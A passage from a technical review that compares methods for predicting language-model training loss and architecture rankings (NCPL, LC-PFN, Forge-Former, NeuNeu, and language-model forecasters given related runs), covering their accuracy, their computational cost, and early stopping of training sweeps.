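| LC-PFN (uses no past runs) | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Averaging similar curves beats NCPL and every language model when runs from the same sweep are available. If no such runs are available, all three predictors that learn from past runs do worse than LC-PFN.

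NCPL's drop to 0.28 may partly reflect how it was retrained. The retrained version predicts the curve from the configuration and the observed 20 percent, without the scaling law that the original uses. Zhang and colleagues had found that removing the law made NCPL's errors four to nine times as large on bigger models. The retraining also lasted only 500 updates, while the original schedule works out to more than 6,000.

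The figure of 0.28 is also noisy. NCPL's skill was higher, at 0.46, in a stricter test where Zhao and colleagues removed the test run's whole source from the training data. For three of the five groups of test runs, the two versions of NCPL had learned from exactly the same data, so most of that difference came from chance in training. Averaging the two versions in those groups gives skills of 0.37 and 0.39, still well below LC-PFN's.

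The original NCPL was harder to test because it needs eight numerical settings, and all eight are reported for only 16 of the 300 runs. On those 16, its error was about half that of repeating the last value and twice that of LC-PFN, which is respectable for a predictor given none of the curve.

The sweep results also affect how we should interpret NCPL's original success. Its larger test models came from the same two projects as its smaller training models, and often used the same optimizers and similar settings. Under the definition in Tea Leaves, many of the test models would probably count as part of the same sweep as the training models. This setup is a reasonable test for a developer scaling up a familiar recipe, but it doesn't show how well NCPL would work for a new project.

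Past runs can help a language model make predictions without retraining. Zhao and colleagues searched a database of 1,726 runs for the three with configurations most similar to the test run's, and added their complete curves to the prompt. The search excluded runs from the test run's own sweep. This reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39 percent. Three random runs reduced it by 3 percent, which could be chance. Allowing runs from the same sweep reduced it by about 80 percent.

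The benefit depends on the database containing closely related runs. With the full database, 93 percent of the retrieved runs came from the test run's own project. Between 11 and 16 percent of the forecasts also became more than twice as bad. A language model may not be necessary. FT-PFN, another network trained on artificial curves, reached a skill of 0.82 with the same three runs, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

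### Predictors trained on different architectures

A predictor meant to help with architecture search should learn from runs in which the architecture varies. In *LLMForge*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than 2,000 random architectures with known validation losses. Their predictor, Forge-Former, is a small transformer that reads an architecture one layer at a time and estimates its loss.

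Their search space lets every layer choose its number of query heads, its number of key-value groups, and the lengths of its query-key and value vectors independently. The attention part of a layer then has

width × (heads + groups) × (query-key length + value length)

parameters. With a width of 512 and both lengths equal to 64, a layer with 8 heads and 8 groups has 1.05 million attention parameters, and so does a layer with 12 heads and 4 groups. Parameter count can't tell those two layers apart, but Forge-Former might. Many other choices do change the count. Halving both vector lengths, for instance, halves it.

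On 411 architectures left out of training, the results were:

| Predictor | Tau | Rho |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forge-Former | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Simple neural network | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Jiang and colleagues compare Forge-Former only with other trained predictors, not with parameter count. This is a serious gap, because non-embedding parameter count reached a tau of 0.847 on the GPT-2 benchmark without any training data. Parameter count may do much worse in Forge-Former's search space, where attention varies more, but they could have checked with almost no extra work.

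Forge-Former is also better at narrowing down the candidates than at finding the very best models. On average, a designer would have to keep the 97 architectures it ranks highest, out of 411, to include all of the true top 1 percent, about four models. With a random ranking, the designer would have to keep about 330. To include all of the true top 5 percent, the designer would have to keep about 262 with Forge-Former's ranking and about 393 with a random one.

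Jiang and colleagues also tested Forge-Former on the smaller set of GPT-2-style models in HW-GPT-Bench. Its tau was 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the benchmark's own neural network. The *NEAR* paper found a tau of 0.92 for parameter count in the benchmark's smallest search space. If the two tests used similar models, training a predictor on thousands of examples improved tau by only about 0.05 over parameter count.

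The paper's best language models provide no further evidence for Forge-Former. One with about 300 million parameters had a lower loss than two larger standard designs that the team retrained with the same recipe. But the search that found it trained every candidate from scratch instead of using the predictor.

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) describes an architecture much more simply, as a list of the names of its components. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats each name as a separate clue, uses the list to predict which of four performance classes a design belongs to. Its F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, were 0.72, 0.67 and 0.48 on held-out designs for three tasks. Always guessing the most common class would be right 65, 67 and 44 percent of the time. The two measures aren't exactly comparable, but the component names seem to add little.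 The list also leaves out dimensions, so it can't show how large a model is.

A text description could in principle cover any architecture. *ONNX-Net* (2025) converts networks from a standard file format into text and trains a language model to rank them. This avoids designing a new encoding for every search space, but the tests use image networks, so they don't show whether the method can predict language-model loss.

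Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested a predictor called NeuNeu on an unfamiliar kind of language model. NeuNeu forecasts accuracy on tasks instead of loss, using the accuracies from the first 20 percent of training and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Average loss doesn't show which tokens a model predicts poorly, and these can differ between two models with the same average.

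NeuNeu was trained on 144 runs of transformers with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The test models included a 7-billion-parameter hybrid of attention and recurrent layers. NeuNeu's average error across all the tests was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a formula that converts average loss into accuracy, even though the formula used the true later losses, which a forecaster wouldn't have. On the hybrid and another unfamiliar model family, the formula's error was about four times as large as on familiar models, while NeuNeu remained the most accurate method.

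This is encouraging evidence that a predictor can work on a new architecture, but NeuNeu already had data from a fifth of the hybrid's training run. Because it predicts how a partly trained model will perform later in training, a designer would still have to start training every candidate.

### What the predictors cost

Each kind of predictor needs different information, and some need far more trained models than others:

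| Predictor | Needed in advance | Needed for each candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter count | Nothing | Its dimensions |
| Law in N and D | Small runs with the same recipe | Its size and amount of training text |
| NCPL | 3,225 logged runs | Its full training configuration |
| Forge-Former | More than 2,000 trained architectures from the search space | The dimensions of every layer |
| LC-PFN | Nothing beyond the released network | The first 20 percent of its training |
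| NeuNeu | 144 logged runs with task results | The first 20 percent of its training, with task results |
| Language model with related runs | A database of past runs | The first 20 percent of its training and its configuration |

Running any of these predictors costs very little compared with the training. In a pilot by Zhao and colleagues, one forecast from a language model given related runs cost about five cents. Letting the model work as an agent, with files and a place to run code, cost two to five times as much as a single call in their main tests and rarely improved the forecast.

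Training 1,000 candidates for 20 percent of a run each takes as much computation as 200 full runs. If Forge-Former's 2,000 training examples were full runs, it would use less computation than partial training only in a search with more than about 10,000 candidates. Using shorter or smaller runs as examples would lower that threshold, but the predictor would then learn to rank those runs rather than full ones.

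Partial training can also save computation if it lets a designer stop bad runs early. Zhao and colleagues replayed six pretraining sweeps from Marin, stopping most runs in each sweep at 20 percent of training and continuing only the one that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best. The gap between the final loss they reached and the best in the sweep was within 1 percent of the sweep's range of losses. This took 29 percent of the computation needed to train every run in full. Continuing the runs that were already ahead took 44 percent to get equally close.

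That saving didn't extend to every kind of run. The team also used the language models to choose which quarter of the runs to continue in each of 33 sweeps and similar groups, and compared this with simply keeping the current leaders. The language models did better in 26 of 533 comparisons, equally well in 366 and worse in 141.

NCPL learns from public logs, so other people have already done the training runs it needs. But those logs mostly cover standard transformers, and a designer with an unusual architecture would have to produce new runs. The designer could then apply NCPL's method more narrowly, by fitting a law in N and D to models trained with one recipe and training a predictor on the remaining error using only architectural details. The conditional scaling law of Bian and colleagues does something similar for width and the balance between attention and feed-forward layers, using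 two fitted curves and about 200 trained models. A learned predictor would have to beat those curves, as well as parameter count, to justify collecting thousands of runs.
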